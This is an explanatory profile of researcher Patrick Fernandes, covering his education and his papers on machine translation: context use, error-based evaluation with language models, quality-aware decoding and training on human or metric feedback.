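# Patrick Fernandes: career and research in machine translation, evaluation and human feedback

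## Who is Patrick Fernandes, and where has Fernandes studied and worked?

Patrick Fernandes is a computer scientist who works on machine translation and, more broadly, natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Fernandes has co-written about 40 papers since 2018, most of them during a doctorate split between Instituto Superior Técnico, an engineering school in Lisbon, and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. Many of the papers are about how to get better translations from a model or how to tell whether a translation is good.

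Fernandes's latest position supported by a dated source is doctoral candidate. Instituto Superior Técnico (2025) scheduled a doctoral examination in electrical and computer engineering for a "Patrick Santos Fernandes" on 17 September 2025, with a thesis title beginning "Understanding". This is very probably the same person. In an interview from some time after September 2024, CMU Portugal, the programme behind the dual degree, listed 2025 as Fernandes's expected graduation year, and Fernandes described the PhD as being about "understanding and aligning models for machine translation". The schedule does not confirm that the examination took place or that Técnico awarded the degree. The profile page CMU Portugal's *Patrick Fernandes* still lists Fernandes as a PhD student, but it may be out of date. The most recent publication in CSAuthors' *Patrick Fernandes*, an online bibliography, is a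 February 2026 report on EuroLLM-22B, a European language model. It is unclear where Fernandes works now.

### The ideas behind the work

Machine translation uses a computer model to translate text from one language to another. For example, the Portuguese verb *perder* can mean "to lose" or "to miss", so a model might translate "Ela perdeu o comboio" as "She missed the train", "She missed her train" or, incorrectly, "She lost the train".

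A language model assigns probabilities to text and can generate it piece by piece. A translation model does much the same, but its probabilities also depend on the source sentence. Decoding uses those probabilities to choose the output text. The usual method looks for the most probable translation, which may not be the best one. For example, a model trained mostly on text where *perder* means "lose" may well translate *perder el tren* as "lose the train" instead of "miss the train".

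A learned metric, such as COMET, is a separate model trained on human ratings to score translations. A good one would rank "She lost the train" last. Quality estimation is harder, because the model must score a translation from the source text alone, without a human reference translation. Human ratings are a form of human feedback, meaning people's judgements of a model's output. A reader could give "She lost the train" 40 points out of 100, rank it third of three, underline "lost" as an error, or correct it. Much of Fernandes's research is about using judgements like these in metrics, and using the metrics in decoding and training.

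### Lisbon, Cambridge and a first paper

Fernandes took a bachelor's degree in information systems and computer engineering at Técnico and an MPhil in advanced computer science at the University of Cambridge. On an early homepage, Fernandes also lists internships at the Spoken Language Systems Lab of INESC-ID, a research institute in Lisbon, at Codacy, a company that checks source code for faults, and with the Deep Program Understanding group at Microsoft Research Cambridge. A spell as an AI resident, a temporary research post, followed at the same Microsoft laboratory. The homepage has no dates for any of this, so the exact order of the early posts is uncertain. (A 2017 paper on technology for people with visual impairment, which bibliographies list under the same name, appears to be a namesake's. None of its other authors ever wrote with Fernandes again.)

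The paper that came out of Microsoft, *Structured Neural Summarization* (Fernandes, Allamanis and Brockschmidt, 2018), deals with both language and program code. It addressed a weakness of the summarisation models of the day, which read a text as a chain of words and in practice often lost track of connections between words that were far apart. Many such connections are easy to find by other means. A parser can show which parts of a program belong together and where a variable last appeared. Standard language tools can work out, with some errors, which phrases in a news story refer to the same person.

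The design adds a graph to a sequence model, which first reads the text in both directions and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Each word becomes a node in the graph, and edges connect nodes that have a known relationship. At every step, each node transforms its neighbours' vectors according to the type of edge, adds them up, and combines the sum with its own vector to get a new one. Eight steps carry information across up to eight edges, so two mentions of a variable can affect each other even when they are hundreds of words apart. An ordinary text generator then writes the summary from the updated vectors.

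Fernandes and the two Microsoft researchers tried this on three tasks: guessing the name of a method (a named block of code) from its contents, writing its documentation, and summarising news articles. On Java method names, the sequence model scored 42.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards the right words and penalises superfluous ones. The hybrid scored 51.4, against 43.0 for the best earlier system. Nearly all the gain came from the graph, since a model with the graph and no sequence reader reached 50.5. Combining the two mattered more for documentation, where the sequence alone scored 35.2, the graph alone 38.9 and both together 45.4.

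The gain was smaller on news articles, which have less explicit structure. The hybrid raised the overlap of single words with the reference summaries from 35.9 to 38.1, still short of the 39.5 of a rival system with a more elaborate output stage. Fernandes and colleagues also gave the plain sequence model the same information about names and references, as extra markers in the text, and it gained only 0.3 points. So the form of the graph seems to have mattered, not just the added information. Results were more mixed with a Transformer, the architecture that later became dominant in the field. Adding the graph greatly improved its results on method names, but on documentation one measure improved and three got worse.

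The paper lists Fernandes's affiliation as Unbabel, a translation company in Lisbon, with a note that Fernandes did the work while at Microsoft. Fernandes was a research intern at Unbabel, where André Martins, soon to be one of Fernandes's two doctoral advisors, also worked.

### A doctorate in two cities

Students in CMU Portugal's dual PhD enrol at both a Portuguese university and CMU. CMU Portugal says students in the 2026 intake will spend two years in Pittsburgh and three in Portugal, funded by Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia, the Portuguese science funding agency. Fernandes's dates fit that pattern. Fernandes enrolled in 2020 and, according to a later homepage, moved to Pittsburgh in September 2021, spent the summer of 2022 as a student researcher at Google in Mountain View, and returned to Lisbon in September 2023 with two years of the PhD left.

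Martins, the advisor in Lisbon, leads SARDINE Lab ("Structure AwaRe moDelIng for Natural LanguagE"), a group at Técnico and Instituto de Telecomunicações that works on translation and the metrics used to evaluate it. Martins also worked at Unbabel, and was its vice president of AI research by the time of the CMU Portugal interview. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), which published a large collection of translated training text in July 2026, lists Martins as a co-author affiliated with TransPerfect, another translation company. Graham Neubig, the advisor in Pittsburgh, runs NeuLab at CMU's Language Technologies Institute, which studies question answering, code generation, multilingual processing, and the evaluation and interpretability of models. Fernandes's stated topics at the start, translation in context and interpretability, fit well with the work of the two groups.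 In the interview, Fernandes described having advisors who "work well together" as lucky.

dblp's *Patrick Fernandes*, a dated list of publications, shows many of the same co-authors from year to year, most of them associated with a particular line of research. Kayo Yin and Fernandes wrote three papers about when a sentence needs the surrounding sentences to be translated correctly, and whether models use them. António Farinhas, listed as a fellow student on SARDINE Lab's *Team* page, worked with Fernandes on using quality scores and human feedback. Their papers, with abstracts in the ACL Anthology's *Patrick Fernandes*, range from a 2022 paper on choosing between candidate translations to a 2024 comparison of ways to use the scores in training. Ricardo Rei was also a co-author of the 2022 paper, and later of the Tower and EuroLLM language models.

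Fernandes probably came to work with Markus Freitag, a researcher at Google, through the summer there. They wrote three papers together in 2023, on how multilingual translation models improve with size, how to sample candidate translations, and how to prompt a language model to mark the errors in a translation. Fernandes began publishing with Sweta Agrawal in 2024. Their joint work is mostly on evaluating translations where context matters, in customer chats and whole paragraphs, and on a dataset of preferences between translations.

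### Explanations as teaching

Fernandes's main paper outside translation from the doctoral years was on interpretability, with Marcos Treviso, another student in Martins's group, as joint first author. Many explanation methods for neural networks highlight the words or image regions that counted most towards an output. Different methods often disagree about the same output, and it is not obvious how to decide which is right. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard based on teaching, in which an explanation is good if it helps a student model learn to predict what a teacher model will do.

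The teacher here is a finished model. The student is a second model, which trains on a limited number of examples. It tries to match the teacher's answers and also to put weight on the same parts of the input as the teacher's explanations do. In training, the student minimises

(difference between the two answers) + β × (difference between the two explanations),

where β sets how much the explanations count. In the test that follows, the student gets new examples without explanations, and its score is the share of them on which it agrees with the teacher. Danish Pruthi, one of the co-authors, had already used this scheme with others in 2020 to compare existing explanation methods. What the 2022 paper added was a way to improve the explanations themselves.

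It does this by putting one optimisation inside another. The student learns from the current explanations, and the explainer then changes in the direction that would have made the student agree more often with the teacher on other examples. The teacher does not change. Fully training a student for every small change to the explainer would take far too much computation, so the method calculates the effect of each change over only one training step. The explainer is simply a set of weights over the teacher's attention heads, the components of a Transformer that determine how strongly each piece of the input influences the others. The weights pass through sparsemax, a function Martins helped invent in 2016, which sets many of them to exactly zero and leaves a small group of heads to examine.

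Learned explanations had a large effect on film reviews. After training on 500 examples, students agreed with a sentiment classifier 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best of five standard methods and 91.5% with learned explanations. The effect nearly vanished on small photographs as the training set grew. With 9,000 examples, learned explanations gave 85.96% and a plain average over all attention heads gave 85.92%. The paper also covers quality estimation for machine translation, measured by the correlation between the student's and teacher's scores. Learned explanations raised this correlation from 0.772 to 0.863 with 4,200 examples, but a simple method based on gradients (how much the output shifts when the input does) reached 0.854 and moved slightly ahead with 8,400. The film review results are therefore the main support for the abstract's claim of a significant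 gain over previous methods.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked three volunteers to rank explanations of image classifications by how closely they matched the way the volunteers would explain such a decision. The learned explanations came first by a wide margin. The panel was small, and the paper thanks Farinhas, a labmate, among others, for taking part in the human evaluation. The ranking measures whether an explanation looks human, not whether it lets a person predict the model's behavior, and the prediction tests used only machines as students. Fernandes and colleagues urge caution about judging explanations by this standard alone, "especially if these statements might have societal impacts".

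## How does Fernandes's work judge whether a translation is good?

A translated sentence can look correct on its own and still be wrong in its document. For example, in "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb," the German translation of "it" should be *sie*, because *Kirche* (church) is feminine. A system that translates one sentence at a time translates the second sentence without the first, so it may choose the neuter *es*. Someone who checks only the second sentence won't notice the error.

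Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) used this example in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. Many translation models could already take the preceding sentences as input, but it was hard to tell whether they used them. The usual check was a contrastive test, which counts how often a model gives the correct translation a higher probability than one with an error, such as the wrong pronoun. Such a test covers only the problems its designers thought of.

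### Does the model use the context?

The paper's alternative, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), covers any use of context that changes the model's probabilities. It relies on cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the reference translation. The better the model predicts the reference, the lower its cross-entropy. CXMI is the drop in cross-entropy when the model sees the context:

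CXMI = H(translation | source) − H(translation | source, context)

Suppose a model gives *sie* a probability of 0.4 without the previous sentence and 0.8 with it. The word's contribution to the cross-entropy falls from −ln 0.4, about 0.92, to −ln 0.8, about 0.22, a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. The gains for the words in each sentence are added up, and CXMI is the average of these sums over all the sentences in a test set. If a misleading context lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the gain would be −0.69.

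Fernandes and Yin's team trained a single model on varying amounts of context, so that it could translate with or without context. Comparing two separate models would have mixed the effect of context with every other difference between them. The team did this for English–German and English–French, using about 200,000 sentences from TED talks per language pair. They then repeated it with larger models that had first been trained on 82 million or 104 million sentence pairs from the web.

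Most of the gain came from the first sentence of context. Further sentences added little, and extra source sentences sometimes reduced the gain. The models used the preceding translation somewhat more than the preceding source text, which the larger models barely used. CXMI agreed only loosely with contrastive tests, with correlations of about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent vocabulary. A high CXMI does not guarantee correct pronouns, though some disagreement is expected because CXMI is meant to cover more than those tests do.

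The same paper proposes context-aware word dropout, a method for making models use context more. During training, it replaces random words in the current source sentence with a placeholder but leaves the preceding sentences intact, which encourages the model to look there for the missing information. No words are replaced when the trained model translates.

Hiding words during training helped smaller models most. On the German pronoun test, hiding a tenth of the words raised the score of a model that saw the previous sentence in both languages from 61.1% to 66.0%. A model without context scored 43.0%. With pretraining, the model already scored 80.3%, and hiding words made no difference. The evidence that the method improves overall translation quality is weaker. BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with a reference translation, rose from 26.85 to 27.72 for the smaller German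 model. But hiding words raised the BLEU score of the model without context by just as much, so the gain probably had little to do with context.

Other researchers have since used CXMI. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) used it to test whether models benefit from information about the speaker and the scene in addition to the preceding sentences.

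### Which words need context?

CXMI gives one number for a whole test set. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), another paper by Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, calculates the gain for each word, so researchers can look for the words that depend most on context. It appeared at ACL 2023, a leading conference in the field, and won a Resource Award there.

The team trained a small model for translating TED talks from English into each of 14 languages, including Arabic, Korean, Portuguese and Turkish. They then went through the words with the largest gains and sorted them by hand into five kinds of problem:

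- Lexical cohesion: a document should keep the same translation for the same thing.
- Formality: French needs a choice between *tu* and *vous*, and Japanese and Korean have systems of honorifics.
- Pronoun choice, as with *sie* and *es*.
- Verb form: English has one simple past form where Spanish has six possibilities.
- Ellipsis: after "They're the ones who know", English allows "I don't", but Turkish has to repeat the verb.

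The result was the Multilingual Discourse-Aware benchmark (MuDA), a set of rules that find such words automatically. For example, a word gets the lexical cohesion tag if the document has already paired it with the same source word at least three times. A system's score depends on how well it reproduces the tagged words of the reference translation. Native speakers checked samples in eight languages and found that at least 88% of the tags were right for every problem except ellipsis, where accuracy ranged from 26% in Korean to 78% in Chinese.

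Context helped only in some cases. Small models given context did significantly better on ellipsis and formality in many languages, but not on lexical cohesion or verb form. Larger models, tested in four languages, generally did better with context, especially when the preceding sentences came from the reference translation rather than the model's own output. In real use there is no reference translation, so a model has to rely on its own output, including any mistakes. Among commercial systems, DeepL beat Google Translate on most measures, and it handled most of the tagged problems better when given whole documents instead of single sentences.

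Those commercial results date from April 2021, and according to the paper, its findings may not apply to newer systems that use large language models. MuDA also marks a good synonym as wrong if the reference uses a different word. Judging quality in context has since become more prominent, and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026), which runs the field's main annual competitions, made it a primary focus of its 2026 evaluation task.

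### Counting errors

MuDA covers only selected words. The standard for judging a whole translation is often Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional annotators mark each error and label its type and severity. A formula then converts these marks into a score. Suppose a translation has one major error, "She lost the train" for "She missed the train", and two minor ones, an awkward phrase and an inconsistent term. The major error counts for 5 points and the minor errors for 1 each, so the penalty is 7.

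Google's version deducts only 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a text too garbled to count as a translation. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment (a sentence or a few), so 25 is also the maximum deduction. The marks show what went wrong and how badly, and people who only have to give a score tend to rush. But expert annotation is slow and expensive.

While working part-time at Google, Fernandes helped develop a cheaper substitute. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoMQM, a prompt that instructs a language model to list the major and minor errors in a translation and the type of each. The prompt includes a few human-annotated examples. A program, rather than the model, then calculates the score by applying the MQM weights to the listed errors.

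Fernandes and his colleagues first tried prompting models for a score from 0 to 100. The models nearly always gave one of a few numbers, such as 0, 50, 90 or 95. Adding examples rarely helped, and after a single example with a score of 79, the models mostly answered 79. With AutoMQM, by contrast, results improved with up to four examples and then levelled off.

The main tests used two sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model, Bison and the larger Unicorn, to judge translations from WMT's 2022 competition. The translations came from 13 English–German systems and 14 Chinese–English systems, with more than 1,300 segments per language pair. The table shows results with a reference translation available. The first column of figures is the share of system pairs that the method ranked in the same order as human annotators. The other two are correlations with human scores for individual segments. MetricX-XXL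 is a learned metric.

| Method | Ranking of systems | English–German segments | Chinese–English segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-XXL | 81.1% | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Bison, score only | 86.4% | 0.394 | 0.322 |
| Bison, AutoMQM | 84.0% | 0.369 | 0.355 |
| Unicorn, score only | 86.4% | 0.401 | 0.349 |
| Unicorn, AutoMQM | 87.6% | 0.432 | 0.442 |

AutoMQM helped the larger model, Unicorn, but made little consistent difference to the smaller one, Bison. Both models were better than MetricX-XXL at ranking systems and clearly worse at scoring segments. This is possible because random mistakes about single segments largely cancel out over a thousand of them. The AutoMQM figures are slightly inflated, because Fernandes and colleagues tried 100 sets of examples for each number of examples and reported results for the best ones. Most sets for Bison came within 0.05 of the best correlation, but that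 margin is larger than Unicorn's gain of 0.031 on English–German. The gain of 0.093 on Chinese–English is more convincing.

The PaLM-2 models found over half of the words in major errors and missed considerably fewer of them than a specialised model trained on many annotations, but they also marked too much text. The errors marked by Unicorn, one of the PaLM-2 models, were about five words long on average, compared with about two for those marked by human annotators.

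Prompting for errors soon became common. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) reused the AutoMQM prompt to study how models use the source text and the reference. *MQM-APE* (2024) built on GEMBA-MQM, a similar method from Microsoft researchers, and added automatic correction of the translation. *CompactQE* (2026), by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, showed that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can mark MQM errors, suggest corrections and rank systems better than traditional learned metrics, all without a reference translation.

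### Testing a paragraph with questions

Two papers from April 2025 took Fernandes's work on evaluation in new directions. The first, *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), returns to the problem of context. Learned metrics are trained mostly on ratings of single sentences, and collecting enough ratings of longer texts would be impractical. The paper proposes a test that needs no ratings of translations. If a translation is good, someone who reads only the translation should be able to answer questions about the original.

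TREQA, a method developed by Fernandes and his colleagues, judges a translation by how well it can be used to answer questions about the text. A language model first writes questions and answers in English about important details in the source text or a reference translation. It can also be given the competing translations, so that its questions can target the places where they differ. A model then answers each question twice, once from the translation and once from the source or reference. A separate learned metric rates how well the two answers match, from 1 to 5, and the translation's score is the average over all questions.

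The main test used 180 pairs of literary paragraphs translated from six languages into English. Experts had picked the better translation in each pair, so guessing would match their choice 50% of the time. With a reference translation, the best version of TREQA agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time, against 62.2% for COMET and 52.2% for chrF, an older measure that compares short sequences of characters. TREQA's lead over COMET was five pairs out of 180. Without a reference, its best result was 57.8%, against 55.6% for the best learned metric.

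TREQA did worse on a second set, where experts had compared Google Translate with human translations of novels. GEMBA-MQM running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching the experts' judgments on 62.0% of German, 54.0% of French and 61.3% of Russian passages. The best TREQA results were 52.0%, 47.3% and 58.7%. Overall, the evidence suggests that TREQA is competitive on literary text and that its questions help explain its scores, but not that it clearly improves on prompting a strong model to find errors.

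The paper also shows that the method can be fragile. When the question-writing model was given the competing translations, it often copied its answers from whichever came first. Accuracy rose sharply when the better translation came first and fell below chance when the worse one did. TREQA therefore discards those answers and generates new ones from the source or reference. The questions could also change from run to run, even with settings meant to prevent it. In other cases, a question repeated a translation's mistake, or the experts' preference was hard to explain.

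### How far can one trust a language model as a judge?

The second 2025 paper, *M-Prometheus* by Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, describes open models trained to assess text in general, in many languages. Fernandes was the third author. The models have 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters and start from Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model. Given a task, a response and some criteria, they write feedback and then a score from 1 to 5. They can also compare two responses and pick one.

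The training data are almost entirely synthetic. The team started with an English collection that GPT-4 had generated, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce new material in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. For translation, Claude wrote 2,000 source texts for each of eight language pairs, and five translations of each text, intended to merit scores from 1 to 5. The 80,000 translation scores therefore record the intended quality of each translation, not a human judgement of it.

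The largest M-Prometheus model matched human rankings of literary translations more closely than GPT-4o did, with a rank correlation of 0.479 against 0.394. The Qwen model it started from scored 0.311. The smallest M-Prometheus model also beat GPT-4o, scoring 0.408, up from 0.154 before training. On general tasks, the largest model beat GPT-4o on one multilingual benchmark (77.3% to 71.9%) but lost on another (79.5% to 85.8%) and in English.

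Pombal and colleagues also varied the training data. With the English collection alone, the correlation on literary translation was 0.284. Adding the translation examples raised it to 0.422 and slightly improved results on one general benchmark. Adding material written directly in three other languages instead raised it to 0.316, whereas machine-translated material in the same languages lowered it to 0.222. In a later paper, *Remedy-R* (2025), a specially trained evaluator with 7 billion parameters beat prompted open models ten times its size on WMT's 2022 data.

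Still, an evaluator that does well on one test set may not do as well on another. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic evaluators on 16 language pairs, using texts chosen to be difficult. Judges built on large language models were best at ranking systems. On individual segments, simple comparisons with a reference did best, ahead of both language models and recent learned metrics. These simple methods included chrF, which had done little better than chance on TREQA's literary paragraphs. Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say it needs more analysis. Two years after AutoMQM, it was also still difficult to identify exactly where errors were and how severe they were, and evaluators could still give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source.

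*North Small Translate* (September 2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, compared evaluators on 24,000 segments in 10 languages, using the company's own human annotations. At the segment level, where language models had struggled at WMT, they agreed with the annotators significantly better than older metrics did. The Cohere and WMT tests used different texts, languages and annotators, so they do not settle which method is best for a new task.

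*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that they score some languages higher than others even when the translations are equally good, so an average over several languages can mislead. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) notes in a review of the research that language models tend to favour their own output, which matters when the same model both translates and judges.

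Human judgement is a less reliable standard than these percentages may make it seem. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks, language models agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with each other, but agreement was low in both cases.

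## How does Fernandes's work use human feedback to improve generated text?

Fernandes was the lead author of *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how researchers had used people's judgements to improve translations, summaries, chatbot replies and other generated text. The best-known method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce text that earns high scores. The survey treats RLHF as one of many methods and offers a common way to describe them all.

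### What counts as feedback?

The survey defines feedback as a function:

h: X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F

A person looks at an input from the set X and one or more outputs, each from a set Y, and returns a judgement from the set F. If there is one output and F is {0, 1}, the person only says whether the output is good or bad. If there are several outputs, F could be the set of all possible rankings. Fernandes and co-authors call this a simplification because people often disagree about the same output, which a single function may not capture.

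The survey covers feedback given as scores, rankings, marked errors, corrections and written comments, such as "Misses the ethical concerns" about a summary. Scores are easy to use but contain little information, and people find it hard to reduce a complex text to one number. Rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores. Comments contain the most detail, but few methods used them.

The survey also classifies feedback by its objective, mostly distinguishing between helpfulness, which includes translating accurately or following instructions, and harmlessness. These two objectives can conflict. To collect feedback on harmlessness, one team wrote rules for a chatbot and asked people whether its replies broke them.

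Feedback can guide training or decoding, and it can come directly from people or from a reward model that imitates their judgments. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Directly from people | Through a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train a dialogue model on answers that people marked as correct | Train a summarisation model to earn high scores from a model of people's rankings |
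| Decoding | Store users' past comments and look them up when a similar request arrives | Generate many translations and keep the one with the highest predicted quality |

A reward model trained on scores learns to minimise the squared difference between its score and the human one. COMET is trained this way, although its developers built it to evaluate translations, not to improve them. Translation researchers can therefore often use an existing metric instead of training a reward model from scratch.

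The survey also covers problems with human judgements. Annotators may disagree because the instructions are unclear or the task is subjective, and people from different demographic or political groups can differ over what is toxic. Annotators can also be wrong even when they all agree. Someone who sees a single text may not think of a better one and so rate it too highly, so the survey suggests having people rank several varied outputs.

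Feedback from AI can reduce the need for annotators. A model can criticise and revise its own output, or a separate model can criticise it. Fernandes and co-authors concluded in 2023 that it was still unclear how much human feedback a model needs. They also suspected that the feedback mattered more than the method of using it.

### Choosing between candidate translations

Fernandes had already worked on feedback in decoding. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues observed that metrics had improved greatly but decoding mostly ignored them. Their approach generates a set of candidate translations, then uses metrics to choose one. Fernandes and Farinhas contributed equally to the paper.

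The simplest way to choose a translation is to score every candidate with a quality estimation model and keep the best. A tuned reranker instead ranks candidates by a weighted sum of the scores from four such models and the translation model's own log-probability. Tuning selects the weights that lead to the best choices on a separate set of texts, as measured by a metric such as COMET.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses among candidate translations using a metric that needs a reference translation. A new text has no reference, so MBR uses the metric to compare each candidate with the others. It then selects the candidate with the highest average agreement with the others.

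Suppose a model produces three candidates for "Ela perdeu o comboio": A, "She missed the train"; B, "She missed her train"; and C, "She lost the train". The metric gives A and B an agreement of 0.8, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.4. The averages are then:

- A: (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75
- B: (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.60
- C: (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55

A wins, even if the model gives C the highest probability. But the method depends on the candidates being good on average. If most of them contained "lost", C might well win.

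MBR decoding also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Fernandes and Farinhas's team used up to 200 candidates for reranking but reported MBR results with only 50. They also tried using the tuned reranker to make a shortlist and MBR decoding to choose from it.

### Can a better score mean a worse translation?

The team tested large models on translation from English into German and Russian, and small models on translation from English into German and French. All four methods got higher COMET scores than beam search, the usual way to search for a probable translation, when COMET or its quality estimation version, COMET-QE, guided the choice. But a system that optimises a metric may exploit the metric's mistakes, so a higher score is weak evidence of better quality. The team therefore asked people to rate the translations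 from 1 to 5. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant improvements over beam search.

| Method | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
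| Reranker, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

Choosing by COMET-QE alone gave worse translations, most clearly in Russian, where the COMET score rose from 0.536 to 0.621 while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. The other methods did better, especially with small models. The tuned reranker may have performed well because it combined several signals, so a flaw in one mattered less.

A second study of the large models used MQM, the error-marking scheme, with scores up to 100. In Russian, the combined method scored 86.8, against 79.8 for beam search and 76.3 for COMET-QE alone. It made about half as many word-choice errors as beam search. In German, the tuned reranker scored slightly higher than beam search (96.2 to 95.7), but MBR decoding scored lower, at 94.4. The strength of the case for using metrics in decoding therefore depends on the model and language.

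Better candidates also help. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, studied how to generate them by random sampling. At each step, a translation model gives a small probability to each of thousands of unsuitable words, and these probabilities can add up. In one example, words with a probability below 2% had a combined probability of 21.4%. Epsilon sampling removes every word whose probability is below a chosen threshold.

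The team generated 1,024 candidate translations per sentence and chose among them using MBR decoding with BLEURT, another learned metric. Professional translators then marked the errors. In English–German, the average penalty was 1.04 with epsilon sampling, 1.13 with the next best sampling method and 1.36 with beam search. Epsilon sampling was also the best machine method in the other three language pairs.

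The same study has a clear example of over-optimisation. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, increased the English–German BLEURT score from 78.6 to 79.6. But the penalty from human raters also rose, from 1.04 to 1.26. Freitag and colleagues call this "reward over-fitting". They also say the method takes too much computation for most uses, since 1,024 candidates require about a million comparisons per sentence.

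Other researchers have looked for ways to use quality scores with less computation. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) describes a translation model that estimates the quality of its own output, so it doesn't need a separate quality model. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) scores partial translations as the model generates them. Neither method guarantees that the scores are right. The more candidates a system searches, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because of a weakness in the metric. At WMT in 2025, for example, some evaluators gave high scores to fluent but unrelated text.

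### Using feedback in training

Reranking adds computation to every translation, whereas training happens once. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, by Ramos, Fernandes and two colleagues (2023), compares feedback at different stages. The team used COMET-QE to filter the training data, keeping the 500,000 highest-scoring of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. They then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model translates a sentence, receives a score from a metric and is adjusted to make high-scoring translations more likely. They also tried reranking and MBR decoding. The table shows English–German results with COMET as both the reward and the metric for MBR decoding.

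| Method | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | 35.04 | 84.4 |
| Filtered data | 35.45 | 85.5 |
| Filtered data and reinforcement learning | 35.90 | 86.7 |
| Filtered data and MBR decoding | 33.58 | 88.0 |
| Filtered data and both methods | 34.92 | 88.1 |

Training on a random subset gave a COMET score of only 83.9, so the gain from filtering came from the choice of examples. Reinforcement learning improved both COMET and BLEU. MBR decoding raised COMET further but lowered BLEU, which may be another sign of over-optimisation. It also took 212 minutes to translate 2,999 test sentences, against 5 minutes for the model trained with reinforcement learning, though that training took 288 minutes. The comparison relies on automatic metrics, so it does not show which translations people would prefer.

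Another way to train on feedback is to show the model pairs of translations, one better than the other. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of such pairs, MT-Pref, in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*. Fernandes was the sixth of eight authors. The team first checked which metric best matched human preferences. For each of two language pairs, a linguist rated five translations of each of 200 texts. The best metric overall was an average of two versions of xCOMET, a learned metric that also marks errors. The translation it scored highest was among the linguist's favourites 47.0% of the time for English–German and 48.7% for Chinese–English. Because of ties, a random pick would have been among them about 26% and 39% of the time, so the metric was a fairly weak guide, especially for Chinese–English.

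MT-Pref contains 18,000 examples in 18 translation directions. For each source text, up to six systems produced a translation, and the metric picked the best and the worst. The team used these pairs to train Tower, a family of translation models that Fernandes helped develop. The main training method makes the better translation more probable relative to the worse one, while a second term keeps the better one probable in absolute terms. Without the second term, a model can widen the gap by making both translations less likely, as happened when the team used a similar method without it.

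Training raised the smaller Tower model's COMET score from 84.3 to 85.1 for translations from English, and from 82.8 to 83.1 for translations into English. It also raised the model's agreement with the linguists' preferences from 53.3% to 59.5%. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that only a human evaluation could confirm whether people prefer the new translations. They also found that GPT-4 had written 45% of the preferred translations in an older dataset, and that the preferred translations tended to be longer. Tower models trained on that dataset wrote significantly longer translations, and it is unclear whether people want the extra length.

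### Rewarding each word

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave the model a reward for each word, because a single score for a whole sentence does not show which words were wrong. Fernandes was the sixth of seven authors. xCOMET marks the errors, and each word gets 8 points if it is correct, 4 if it is part of a minor error, 2 for a major error and 1 for a critical one. If xCOMET marked "lost" as a major error in "She lost the train", the four words would get 8, 2, 8 and 8 points.

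These gradual steps worked better than the steeper penalties normally used in MQM. On English–French, the gradual scale gave a COMET score of 87.2. The MQM scale gave 86.0, which was no better than ordinary training on reference translations.

Two professional translators rated 200 English–German examples from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 66.9 and 56.1 for word-level rewards, 66.8 and 57.6 for sentence-level rewards, and 64.5 and 54.2 for ordinary training. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have helped, but word-level rewards did not clearly help more than sentence-level rewards, even though they had raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.3. In a second test, which used newer texts and deliberately included long ones, word-level rewards scored 82.6 on average, 2.3 points more than sentence-level rewards, with larger gains on longer texts. This fits the reasoning behind the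 method, since a single score gives less information about each word as the text gets longer.

### From translation to following instructions

MBR decoding can work for any kind of text, given a suitable way to compare candidates. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported gains on many tasks and showed that several recent methods were special cases of it. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and four colleagues, 2024) then applied MBR decoding to models that answer users' requests.

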